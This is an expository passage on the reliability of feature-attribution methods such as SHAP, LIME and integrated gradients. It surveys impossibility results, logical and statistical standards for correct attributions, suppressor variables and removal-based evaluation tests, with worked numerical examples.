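The theorem leaves open the possibility that training usually produces models for which attributions work. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. On four of the five tabular data sets, accuracy was 100 per cent for the origin of wines, 80 per cent for the outcome of credit applications, 99 per cent for the outcome of chess positions and 85 per cent for the location of proteins in bacteria. On the fifth, the age of abalone, the networks had a mean squared error of 4.5. The other three data sets contained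 images, and accuracy was 99 per cent for handwritten digits, 90 per cent for clothes and 80 per cent for everyday objects.

For each network, the researchers took 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, with the feature's value spread over 10 per cent of its full range in either direction. They ran the network on these copies to get the correct answers. For recourse, they recorded whether the average output was higher when the feature went up than when it went down. For dependence on a feature, they recorded whether the output varied more than in 80 per cent of comparison cases. They then tried to recover these answers from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs. On images, they treated single pixels as features and tested a sample of ten.

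SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did much better on some tabular datasets. These included the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs for nearby inputs. On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

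The recourse experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. It tested the rule that raising a feature helps if the feature's attribution is above the cut-off. In a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, so someone with below-average savings gets a negative attribution even if higher savings always help. When people are spread evenly on both sides of the average, this rule would do no better than chance, even though dividing each attribution by that difference would recover the coefficient exactly.

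Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, which fits this explanation. No value lies below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign of an attribution in a linear model always matches the sign of the coefficient.

Bilodeau and colleagues took their prediction rule from published applications, so their experiment shows that a common way of reading attributions fails. SHAP did little better in the experiment on dependence, which the problem with signs does not affect because it used only the size of the attribution.

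### Asking the model directly

Someone who can compute an attribution can also run the model, so Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing it directly. To find out whether a feature affects an output, one can try random values within the range of interest and see whether the output changes.

This works if there is a limit L on how fast the output can change as the feature changes. If the feature can move by up to δ and the user cares about changes in output of at least ε, then n runs of the model give a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

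1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a movement of 5 per cent and a change in output of 1 per cent, the formula gives a sensitivity of 92 per cent for a single feature after five runs. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features move together. For ten pixels that may form a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent requires about 20,000 runs.

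Assuming such a limit L does not solve the problem for attributions, because the models used in the proof can satisfy it too. Attributions also don't necessarily take less computation than finding the correct answers directly. For the tables, each SHAP explanation combined 100 background records with 500 sampled coalitions, or 50,000 combinations. Finding the correct answers for all the features of a ten-column table took 200 runs. The Shapley calculation combines its many runs into averages that measure something else.

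One drawback of querying the model directly is that the user must first decide which change matters and how large it is. Attributions seem attractive partly because they avoid that decision.

### How rich the class of models has to be

Defenders can object that a worst case over a huge class of models is weak evidence about the model a bank actually uses. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary statistical tests are also judged by their worst case. A test with a 5 per cent error rate must stay within that rate in every state of the world that fits the hypothesis, including unlikely ones.

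The sign of an attribution can differ from the sign of the model's slope. One example is the family of models f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, x averages 0 and x² averages just over 1/2. At x = 1, the attribution is roughly a/2 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the slope is positive but the attribution is negative when a is between 1/2 and 2, which happens about 29 per cent of the time. The attribution's sign is therefore usually right in this family, but it is wrong too often for anyone who needs to rely on it, and these models are far simpler than a neural network.

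Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much a user must already know about the model before an explanation adds anything. Their user knows the class of models and the output for one input, and then receives an explanation of that output. They set a low bar for calling the explanation informative, since it only has to be able to rule out one previously possible set of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

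Interventional SHAP values do not restrict what a decision tree of unlimited depth can predict on a sample of other inputs. A decision tree computes its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and its depth is the maximum number of tests in a series. The SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can give each sampled input its own tiny region, in which no point shares a feature value with the explained input. Its predictions on the sample can therefore take any values without changing the SHAP values.

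A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs. A large enough sample can include all of them, which leaves no freedom to adjust the tree's SHAP values. The explanation then rules out some possibilities, so SHAP becomes informative.

Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for gradients, which are uninformative unless something limits how quickly the slope can change. A gradient describes the model at a single point, and without such a limit the slope can change sharply just beyond it. The problem therefore isn't unique to Shapley values, although Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest that gradients work better for small changes in practice.

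### Linear and additive models

The impossibility theorem does not apply to linear models, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show how far this extends to nearly linear models. They consider methods that explain an output against a single baseline input, satisfy completeness and linearity, and assign zero to unused features. If the model is smooth and the method's attributions do not change too much when the model changes slightly, each attribution is close to the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline. Dividing the attribution by that distance therefore gives a reasonable forecast of how a nearly linear model's output will change with the feature. But the possible error grows with the model's greatest curvature anywhere in the input space, so a bend far from the applicant can still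 make the forecast inaccurate.

A guarantee also exists for a much larger class of models, generalized additive models (GAMs), which have one curve per feature and no interactions. Molnar used these models to defend SHAP. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that interventional Shapley values recover the curves exactly, even if the features are correlated. Each feature's share is the height of its curve at the person's value minus the curve's average height.

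This lets a reader make some correct predictions from attributions. Suppose a bank's model is a GAM and two applicants, Ann and Ben, have income attributions of 2 and 5. If Ann had Ben's income and everything else stayed the same, her output would rise by exactly 3. But neither attribution predicts the output at an income for which no attribution has been computed. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP remains uninformative even for GAMs if the curves are trees of unlimited depth, because one point on a curve need not constrain the rest.

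When features interact, differences between a feature's shares don't reliably predict how the output will change. In the original worked example, 2a + 4ab, b has a share of 1.5 at a = 1, b = 1, −1.5 at a = 1, b = 0, and −0.5 at a = 0, b = 0. Subtracting the second or third share from the first suggests that changing b from 1 to 0 in the first record lowers the output by 3 or by 2, respectively. The output actually falls by 4.

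Bordt and von Luxburg's remedy is to report interactions separately instead of dividing them among the features. Their n-Shapley values give a number to every group of up to n features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1. For 2a + 4ab, the 2-Shapley values are:

| Input | a alone | b alone | a and b together | Output, including the baseline of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
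| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Changing b lowers b's own term by 2 and the joint term by 2, which accounts for the full drop of 4. In general, if no interaction in a model involves more than n features, the n-Shapley values recover the model's components. This holds for interventional values, and for conditional values if the features are independent.

But n may have to be large. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict incomes relied on interactions among many features at once. They could precisely estimate an artificial interaction among three features but could only detect one among seven, because a precise estimate would have taken too many samples. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, heard von Luxburg present the result in 2023 and concluded that the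 guarantees hold in simple cases "where we don't really need explanations".

That is a little harsh, because someone who receives a model from a supplier may not know that it is additive, and n-Shapley values can help them find out. But anyone free to choose the model could train a GAM and read its curves directly. On the four data sets Bordt and von Luxburg tried, GAMs without interactions were fairly competitive with more complicated models, though the more complicated models usually did slightly better on the harder tasks.

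### The same shares, different rankings

Users who don't need an exact forecast may still want to know which features to look at first. One way to score a ranking of features is to add them to the coalition in that order and sum the coalition's value after each addition, so rankings that raise the value early score higher. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that Shapley values do not determine the best ranking by this measure.

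This is because different games can have the same Shapley values. Adding the same amount to the value of a coalition and to that of its complement (all the players outside it) never changes any player's Shapley value. The second game below comes from subtracting 3 from the value of the coalition containing only feature 1 and from that of its complement, features 2 and 3.

| Coalition | First game | Second game |
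|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1 in both games. In the first, the order 1, 2, 3 is best, with a total of 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. In the second, that order scores only 11, and the best order is 2, 1, 3, which scores 13. Feature 1 has the largest share in both games, but in the second it adds value only when another feature is already present.

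Li and colleagues prove that, with three or more players, one can divide the possible orders into at least two groups so that, for any game and any group, another game has the same Shapley values and all its best orders in that group. They attribute this to linearity and note that Bilodeau and colleagues' proof exploits the same weakness. They also give two four-player games where ranking by Shapley values produces the best order for each game but the worst order for their sum.

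Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, so any method that reports only ten numbers has to discard most of the information in the coalition values. Dropping linearity can change which information a method discards, but it can't prevent the loss.

Li and colleagues compared six nonlinear methods with eleven linear ones, including the Shapley value, on tree-based models for 12 data sets. A nonlinear method had the best average score on ten of the data sets, sometimes by a tiny margin, and no single method was best on all 12. The results give someone who cares about this kind of ranking a reason to choose a method by its score on that task. They don't show that any of the nonlinear methods gives the right attribution for other purposes.

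### Building attributions from simple models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity. They begin with models that output 1 inside a rectangular region of the input space and 0 outside it, which they think are simple enough that the explanation is clear. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous model. Once one has decided how to explain the simple models, linearity therefore extends the explanations to other continuous models, provided that similar models get similar attributions.

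For two features between 0 and 1, they suggest giving the first feature a score only if its value falls within the region's range for that feature. The score is larger when the region covers more of the second feature's range, because the first feature then does more to determine whether the output is 1. They score the second feature the same way. For a general model, each feature's attribution is then the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies.

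For 2a + 4ab at a = 1, b = 1, with both features now free to take any value from 0 to 1, this method gives 4 for a and 3 for b. These are the values of the one-feature coalitions in the original example, and the Shapley value is calculated partly from them. They do not add up to the output, and the applicant can't use them to predict the effect of a small change either, because each one averages over the other feature's whole range.

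Other starting explanations produce other attributions. One of them recovers the coefficients of a linear model, which do predict the effect of a change. In this framework, choosing an attribution method means choosing how much weight to give each part of the input space for each feature. This makes the choice more explicit than a list of axioms does, but the user still has to make it.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also derive a check on whether a choice of weights is optimal. It measures how many of the truly important features an attribution finds, and they work it out for linear models, whose coefficients show which features those are. Although their approach starts from first principles, the check still requires a known correct answer, which they acknowledge is not always available.

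### What failed forecasts do to the objection

The claim that a positive attribution means "raise this feature and the output will rise" is falsifiable in Popper's sense, so critics who say that nothing could count against a Shapley explanation are wrong about explanations read this way. Defenders gain little from this, because the claim is false in general. In Kumar and colleagues' model, raising x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 2 to 1.99.

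An attribution offered without this reading is harder to refute. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in a rich enough class of models, any attribution for a feature is compatible with any pattern of outputs near the input. "Savings contributed 10 points" is then compatible with any change in the score if the applicant saved slightly more or less. This result is the non-falsifiability objection in mathematical form, but it applies only to nearby inputs. In the savings-rating example, a score of 50 and an attribution of 10 still imply an average score of 40, which the bank could check.

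None of this counts against the axioms, which were never meant to provide a forecast. A defender can treat the Shapley value as only a summary, but that leaves the applicant's question unanswered. Alternatively, the defender can keep a forecast and specify which models it covers. For example, if the bank says that its model has no interactions, the difference between Ann's and Ben's income shares predicts exactly how much Ann's output would change if she had Ben's income. The bank can run the model on that input, and if the prediction is wrong, either the model has interactions or someone miscalculated the shares.

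## Whether correct answers can be known in advance

A Shapley attribution that fails as a forecast can still be a correct account of something else. To show that it is simply wrong, a critic has to know at least part of the correct attribution without relying on the method under test. Two groups of researchers think this is possible. One, led by the computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva, uses logic to determine which features a prediction depends on. The other, which includes Stefan Haufe and Rick Wilming in Berlin, generates data from known equations, so the researchers know which features carry information about the target. Both groups find that SHAP gives credit to features that, by their standards, deserve none.

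### Relevance as a matter of logic

Marques-Silva's group defines a feature's relevance in terms of sufficient sets. A set of features S is sufficient for the model's prediction at input v if f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on S. S is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and the group calls a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these minimal sets, and irrelevant otherwise. For models with numerical outputs, the user chooses a tolerance δ and treats outputs as the same if they differ by no more than δ.

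One can also ask which features would have to change for the prediction to change. The minimal sets of such features together contain exactly the features found in the minimal sets that guarantee the prediction. An irrelevant feature therefore appears in neither kind of set, and the group concludes that its importance should be zero. Irrelevant features can be identified from the model alone, without consulting an expert.

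In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) apply this standard to a small decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student at a college will take up. The tree predicts one activity for every honors student. Among other students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban households, four for the remaining arts students, and none for those who don't study arts. The student in question is an honors student from an urban household who studies sciences, so the tree predicts one activity.

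Honors status alone guarantees this prediction, and taking it away changes the prediction to 0. Household and field of study are irrelevant. The Shapley calculation, with all 12 combinations of features equally likely, uses these averages:

| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| honors | 1 |
| urban | 5/3 |
| sciences | 1/2 |
| urban and sciences | 1/2 |
| honors and any others | 1 |

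Honors status lowers the average by 5/12 in the two orders where it enters first, and by 2/3 in the order where only the household is already known. It raises the average by 1/2 in the other three orders, where the field is already known. These changes cancel, so honors status has a Shapley value of 0. The household gets 1/12 and the field gets −1/2. Honors status is the only relevant feature, yet the household and the field account for the whole difference from the baseline.

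This result depends on students very different from the one in question. If the tree predicted three and two activities for the arts students without honors, instead of seven and four, the shares would be 0.28 for honors status, 0.03 for the household and −0.22 for the field. Honors status would then rank first, even though the tree's predictions for honors students would not change. Bilodeau and colleagues used the same freedom to change a model far from the input in their impossibility proof.

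All these shares are correct for their games. Someone who did not know the student's honors status would have good reason to lower their estimate on hearing that she studied sciences, because that rules out the four and the seven. But the example refutes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that the axioms together ensure that the contributions reflect any effect a feature has on the output, because honors status affects the output here and its contribution is zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which makes an earlier version of the argument, quotes this claim.

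The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* describes a model with two binary features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output, but the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is α, for any α other than 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives a similar example with continuous features and a limit on how fast the output can change, so the problem isn't confined to trees with abrupt jumps.

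Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features, at all 16 possible inputs, to see how common such cases are.

| Conflict with logical relevance | Functions with at least one such input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero share | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a share of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
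| An irrelevant feature has the largest share | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The middle column looks worse because one bad input out of 16 is enough to count a function as failing. By the logical standard, SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for about one input in ten. These rates cover all possible functions, however, and trained models are not a random sample of those functions.

### Changing the game to fit the standard

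The group does not want to abandon Shapley values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function, and replace it with one that takes only two values:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

A feature now gets credit in an order of entry only if adding it to the features already entered guarantees the prediction for the first time. For the honors student, that feature is always honors status, so it scores 1 and the other two features score 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this value function a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also work for predictions such as "cat" or "dog", which have no meaningful average.

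The new scores are Shapley values, so they satisfy the four axioms. The old scores satisfied them too, so checking the axioms could not have revealed the fault that the new scores are meant to correct.

The repair also loses information that SHAP users may want. The scores always add up to 1, so they can't divide the 12-percentage-point gap between a loan applicant's default probability and the average among the features. They are never negative, so they don't show whether income raised or lowered that probability.

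For numerical outputs, the correct answer also depends on the tolerance. Take 2a + 4ab at a = 1, b = 1, where the output is 6. If the tolerance is less than 4, only a and b together are sufficient, and each gets 1/2. If it is 4 or 5, knowing a = 1 is enough, because the output can then only be 2 or 6, so a gets 1 and b gets 0. A user who disliked the answer about whether b is relevant could therefore change it by picking another tolerance.

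The new scores can also be slow to compute, because confirming a guarantee means ruling out every exception. Létoffé and colleagues prove that calculating them is NP-hard, even for some types of logical circuit whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

They therefore offer sSHAP, a compromise that needs less computation. It runs the existing SHAP software on a modified model that outputs 1 if the original prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. This works for the honors student, since only honors status affects whether the prediction stays at 1. Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools on six small trees with 112 possible inputs in total. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and sSHAP did so for none.

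But sSHAP does not solve the problem for a model that already has only two outputs. Marques-Silva and Huang's earlier paper contains a tree that outputs 1 if its first feature is 0 and exactly one of its other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and the last three features guarantee this whatever the first one is. Yet the first feature has a Shapley value of 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Modifying the model as sSHAP does would only reverse the signs. The sufficiency game assigns 0 to the first feature and 1/3 to each of the others.

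### nuSHAP and the limits of a sample

*The Explanation Game* introduced a tool called nuSHAP in 2025 to make the sufficiency game practical. It estimates the scores from randomly chosen feature orders, using an algorithm that keeps the error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability (0.0015 and 98.5 per cent in the paper's experiments). To save time, nuSHAP uses only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, to check whether a set of features is sufficient. The paper calls the results "data-accurate, but not model-accurate".

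This qualification weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose the sample contains only the honors student and an urban arts student without honors. Either honors status or field of study is enough to tell the two apart, so each gets a score of 1/2, even though field of study is irrelevant in the full model. The problem shrinks as the sample covers more of the possible inputs, but covering all of them is rarely feasible with many features.

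The researchers compared how nuSHAP and SHAP ranked features on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris, a small data set of flower measurements, but 0.37 for a data set on adult incomes and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They concluded that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all their tests.

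That conclusion assumes that nuSHAP's rankings are correct. Without that assumption, the experiment shows only that the two tools usually disagree, as one would expect of Shapley values for different games. On the digits, nuSHAP checked sufficiency against only about 2,900 images of 784 pixels each, so its rankings may be far from those that a check against all possible images would give.

Speed is less of an obstacle in practice than in theory. nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, although it was slower on several of the smaller data sets. In a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype. No polynomial-time algorithm for the exact scores exists yet, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* lists computing them as an open problem.

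### Variables that help without informing

Haufe and Wilming's group uses the data to determine which answers are correct. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. Age alone doesn't help predict the disease, but a model that includes age can adjust for its effect on blood pressure and so make better predictions. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

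The simplest case has a target s and an unrelated disturbance d. The first feature mixes them, and the second records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. Without x₂, a model could only estimate how much of x₁ was disturbance, yet x₂ alone contains no information about s.

If s and d both average zero, the formula for linear models gives x₁ an interventional share of s + d and x₂ a share of −d. The conditional version differs but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose s and d are each equally likely to be 1 or −1.

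| s | d | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Interventional shares of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional shares of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and −1 | −1/2 and −1/2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 and 1 | −1 and 0 |

In the two middle rows, the interventional version gives all the credit to x₂ and none to x₁, the only feature that is informative by itself. Under the conditional version, learning x₂ first never changes the expected output. But when x₁ = 0 is already known, the target is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and x₂ determines which, so the conditional version also gives credit to x₂, the suppressor.

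### The statistical standard and its benchmarks

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) adopt what they call a tentative definition, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this definition, x₂ should get zero in every row of the table.

Wilming and colleagues study a more general case in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c. The most accurate linear model gives the suppressor a weight of −cσ₁/σ₂ for every unit of weight on the informative feature. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 80 per cent as large in magnitude as the informative feature's. A method that relies on these weights will assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated.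 Wilming and colleagues derived this result for most of the methods they studied, including Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients. Model complexity can't explain the result, since the model is linear and has only two features.

One method, known as the pattern method, passes because it uses the data as well as the model. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how far the two vary together. In the simple example, the output equals s, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets zero.

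Benchmarks with known answers support the theory. In 2022, Wilming and colleagues tested common explanation methods on synthetic data and found that most of them highlighted suppressors. But the pattern method was designed for linear relationships, and in a later benchmark Clark and colleagues found that an extension of it to neural networks performed poorly on non-linear data. In 2025, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen introduced PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation to the model around one input and then applies a similar correction. On a benchmark of non-linear problems, it reduced false positives, meaning features that receive credit without any association with the target.

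Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue from these results, in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, that suppressors can mislead people who use attributions to check models, find faults in data, make discoveries or choose what to change. A radiologist might reject a good model because its attributions highlight tissue unrelated to cancer, when the model uses that tissue only to correct for something else. A scientist might be misled into looking for a link between the disease and age.

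Haufe and colleagues object that many explanation methods begin as an algorithm, with no separate statement of the problem, so that "the method defines the problem it solves". This is close to the non-falsifiability objection, since such a method can't give a wrong answer. They regard axioms as useful sanity checks that don't define what a correct explanation is. They want researchers to state the problem formally, design a method for it, and then test the method on data where the correct answer is known.

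Wilming and colleagues' own standard is incomplete, though, because it determines when a feature should get zero importance but not how much importance any other feature should get. It also handles interactions poorly. If a target is 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then neither feature alone is associated with the target. By their rule neither can be important, although together they determine the target completely. A rule based on features' joint association with the target would avoid this result, but it would also allow the suppressor x₂ to count as important, because x₂ is informative about s once x₁ is known.

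### One input with incompatible answers

The logical and statistical tests can conflict on the same prediction. For example, the model x₁ − x₂ outputs 1 at x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1. Neither value guarantees that output on its own, because the output would be −1 if x₂ were 1 or if x₁ were −2. Both features are therefore relevant under the logical test, which requires a nonzero score for x₂. The statistical test requires that score to be exactly zero, so no attribution can pass both.

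| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Logical test | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency game | 1/2 | 1/2 | pass | fail |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | pass | fail |
| Interventional Shapley values | 0 | 1 | fail | fail |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, x₂ first | 1 | 0 | fail | pass |

The last row uses Frye and colleagues' method of adding causes before effects. The disturbance recorded in x₂ is one of the causes of x₁, so the method adds x₂ first, when it does not change the expected output. This gives the result Haufe and Wilming's group wants, but only if the analyst knows how the disturbance got into the data.

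Both tests are sound, but the correct attribution can be known in advance only after someone has said what it is for. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor for x₂ breaks should use the logical test, since the model needs that reading to get the answer right. A doctor looking for signs of a disease should use the statistical test.

This distinction could decide a legal case. Haufe and colleagues argue that a high attribution for a protected characteristic, such as age, doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses it for prediction, because the model may only be removing age-related variation from other features. A regulator might reply that if changing the age in an applicant's file changes the decision, the model uses age. Haufe and colleagues would answer that nobody can change a person's age and leave everything that depends on it the same. In the simple example, a real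 change in the disturbance would alter x₁ and x₂ together and leave the output at s. Janzing and colleagues made the same distinction between a feature of the world and a number entered into a program, but used it to defend interventional Shapley values.

### Whether SHAP set out to meet either standard

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* quotes a defense of SHAP based on its record. Researchers have used it widely, it has contributed to discoveries reported in leading journals, and other papers had cited Lundberg and Lee's article more than 34,000 times by May 2025. The critics answer that popularity can't establish rigor. They are right. The discoveries would be good evidence only if someone had also counted the false leads SHAP produced.

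Defenders have a better reply, which is that a Shapley value is a summary, and SHAP's definition doesn't mention guarantees or associations with a target. In the college example, the field of study gets −1/2 because learning that the student studies sciences lowers the expected prediction in some orders, whether or not the field is relevant to the guarantee.

A defender could also reasonably object to parts of the logical standard. It ignores probability, so a set of features that guarantees the prediction in all but one of a million combinations counts as insufficient, just like a set that guarantees it in half of them. Unless the user restricts the inputs, the exception may be a combination that never occurs, which is also the main complaint against interventional Shapley values. And if a model has hundreds of features, some odd combination may be able to change almost any prediction, which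 would make nearly every feature relevant.

The statistical standard is open to the same complaint as the human-drawn box around the butterfly, because it tests an explanation of the model against a fact about the target. A model that subtracts x₂ responds to x₂, whether or not x₂ is associated with the disease.

The defenders' reply works only for people who claim no more for the shares than the definition supports. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did claim more, and so does anyone who reads a ranking of Shapley values as a list of the features that mattered most. The counterexamples refute those claims. If "importance" in a SHAP plot means only a share of the difference from the average, many users lose their reason for looking at the plot.

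### From small examples to trained models

All the cases with known answers are much simpler than the models people want to explain. They can still refute a general claim, such as that a share of zero means no effect, because one counterexample is enough, however artificial. *The Explanation Game* describes choosing a tree's outputs so that the relevant features would get exactly zero. This is a fair way to show that the axioms don't rule out such cancellations, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in a trained model.

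Suppressors probably arise more naturally. Haufe and colleagues say they are common in real data, and give lighting and weather in photographs as possible examples. Wilming and colleagues' formula shows that an optimal linear model will exploit any correlated noise in their setting. But a model trained on limited data may learn the correction badly or not at all. Neither paper measures how much of the credit in real SHAP explanations goes to suppressors.

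An analyst can partly check this on real data by testing whether a highly ranked feature is associated with the target. If it isn't, the feature may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with others, as in the example where exactly one of two features has to be 1. Expert judgment can't replace such checks because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, experts can hold mistaken beliefs.

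Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure, because a method that passes a benchmark may still fail on problems the benchmark does not contain. The pattern method, for example, gives the right answer in the linear examples, but its extension did poorly on non-linear data. The benchmark's designers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Wilming and colleagues make this point about a rival set of synthetic tests by Agarwal and colleagues, which they think are better suited to debugging a model than to learning about the world. Crediting a suppressor could raise a method's score on those tests and lower it on the tests by Wilming and colleagues.

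The bank could narrow the gap by planting a known answer in real data. It could add random noise to its applicants' recorded incomes, store the noise in a new column and retrain its model. The new column would have no association with default, so its attribution should be zero by the statistical standard. It should often be more than zero by the logical standard, because the model would need the column to recover the true incomes. The bank would have to choose between these standards before it could judge whether SHAP's attribution was correct.

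## What tests run on the model can show

The bank can also test an attribution without planting a known answer in its data or otherwise knowing the correct attribution in advance. It can change an applicant's details, rerun the model and see whether the output moves as the attribution implies. It can compare the attribution with one from an untrained model, or retrain the model and see whether the attribution stays the same.

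### Removing features

A deletion test checks an attribution's ranking of the features. The analyst replaces the features with neutral values one by one, starting with the top-ranked, and records the model's output after each replacement until no original values remain. If the ranking is good, the output should drop early, so the area under the curve of recorded outputs should be small. An insertion test starts from the neutral input and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is better.

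A model that computes 2a + 4ab outputs 6 when a = 1 and b = 1. With 0 as the neutral value, setting a to 0 cuts the output by 6, and setting b to 0 cuts it by 4.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 6, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 2, 6 | 5 |
| b, then a | 6, 2, 0 | 5 | 0, 0, 6 | 3 |

Feature a ranks first in both tests and also has the larger Shapley value (2.5, against 1.5 for b), but the sizes do not agree. Setting each feature to 0 separately produces drops that add up to 10, although the output can fall by only 6, because the term 4ab vanishes each time and is counted twice. Using a = 0, b = 0 as the Shapley baseline too would raise the Shapley values to 4 and 2, which still don't match the drops.

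These scores depend only on the order of the features. Shares of 2.25 and 1.75, or 3 and 1, would score the same as 2.5 and 1.5, so a good score is no evidence for equal weights. Li and colleagues found games in which even exact Shapley values give a poor ranking by a measure of this kind, so a bad score doesn't prove a miscalculation. A model that relies on a suppressor variable will perform worse without it, so crediting the variable improves the score in removal tests, although Haufe and Wilming's group considers that credit a mistake.

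Other tests use the sizes of the attributions. One, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of features and correlates the sum of each group's attributions with the drop in output. The worked example has only three groups to remove: a, b, and both. The result depends on how the test removes features.

| How the test removes a feature | Shares 2 and 2 | Shares 2.5 and 1.5 | Shares 3 and 1 |
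|---|---|---|---|
| sets it to 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| averages over its possible values | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A test can favor one split of credit over another, but the Shapley split does better than a split of 3 and 1 only if the test removes features the same way the Shapley calculation did.

Removal also creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-ranked features from the training data as well, retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. This deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different model. If b always equals a, a model retrained without a can use b and lose no accuracy, even if the original model used only a. Retraining shows whether a feature carries information that the others lack. That is useful when choosing features, but may be of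 little help in explaining the model the bank already has.

### Scores that choose their own winner

A feature's Shapley value is an average of the effects of hiding that feature, so a test that hides features in the same way repeats part of the calculation.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem is general. Many scores measure how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs on artificially altered copies of an input. For any such score, one can work out which explanation scores best, and a method that always returns that explanation will get the top score by definition. Depending on how the score makes the copies and weights the errors, that method may be LIME, the gradient or SHAP.

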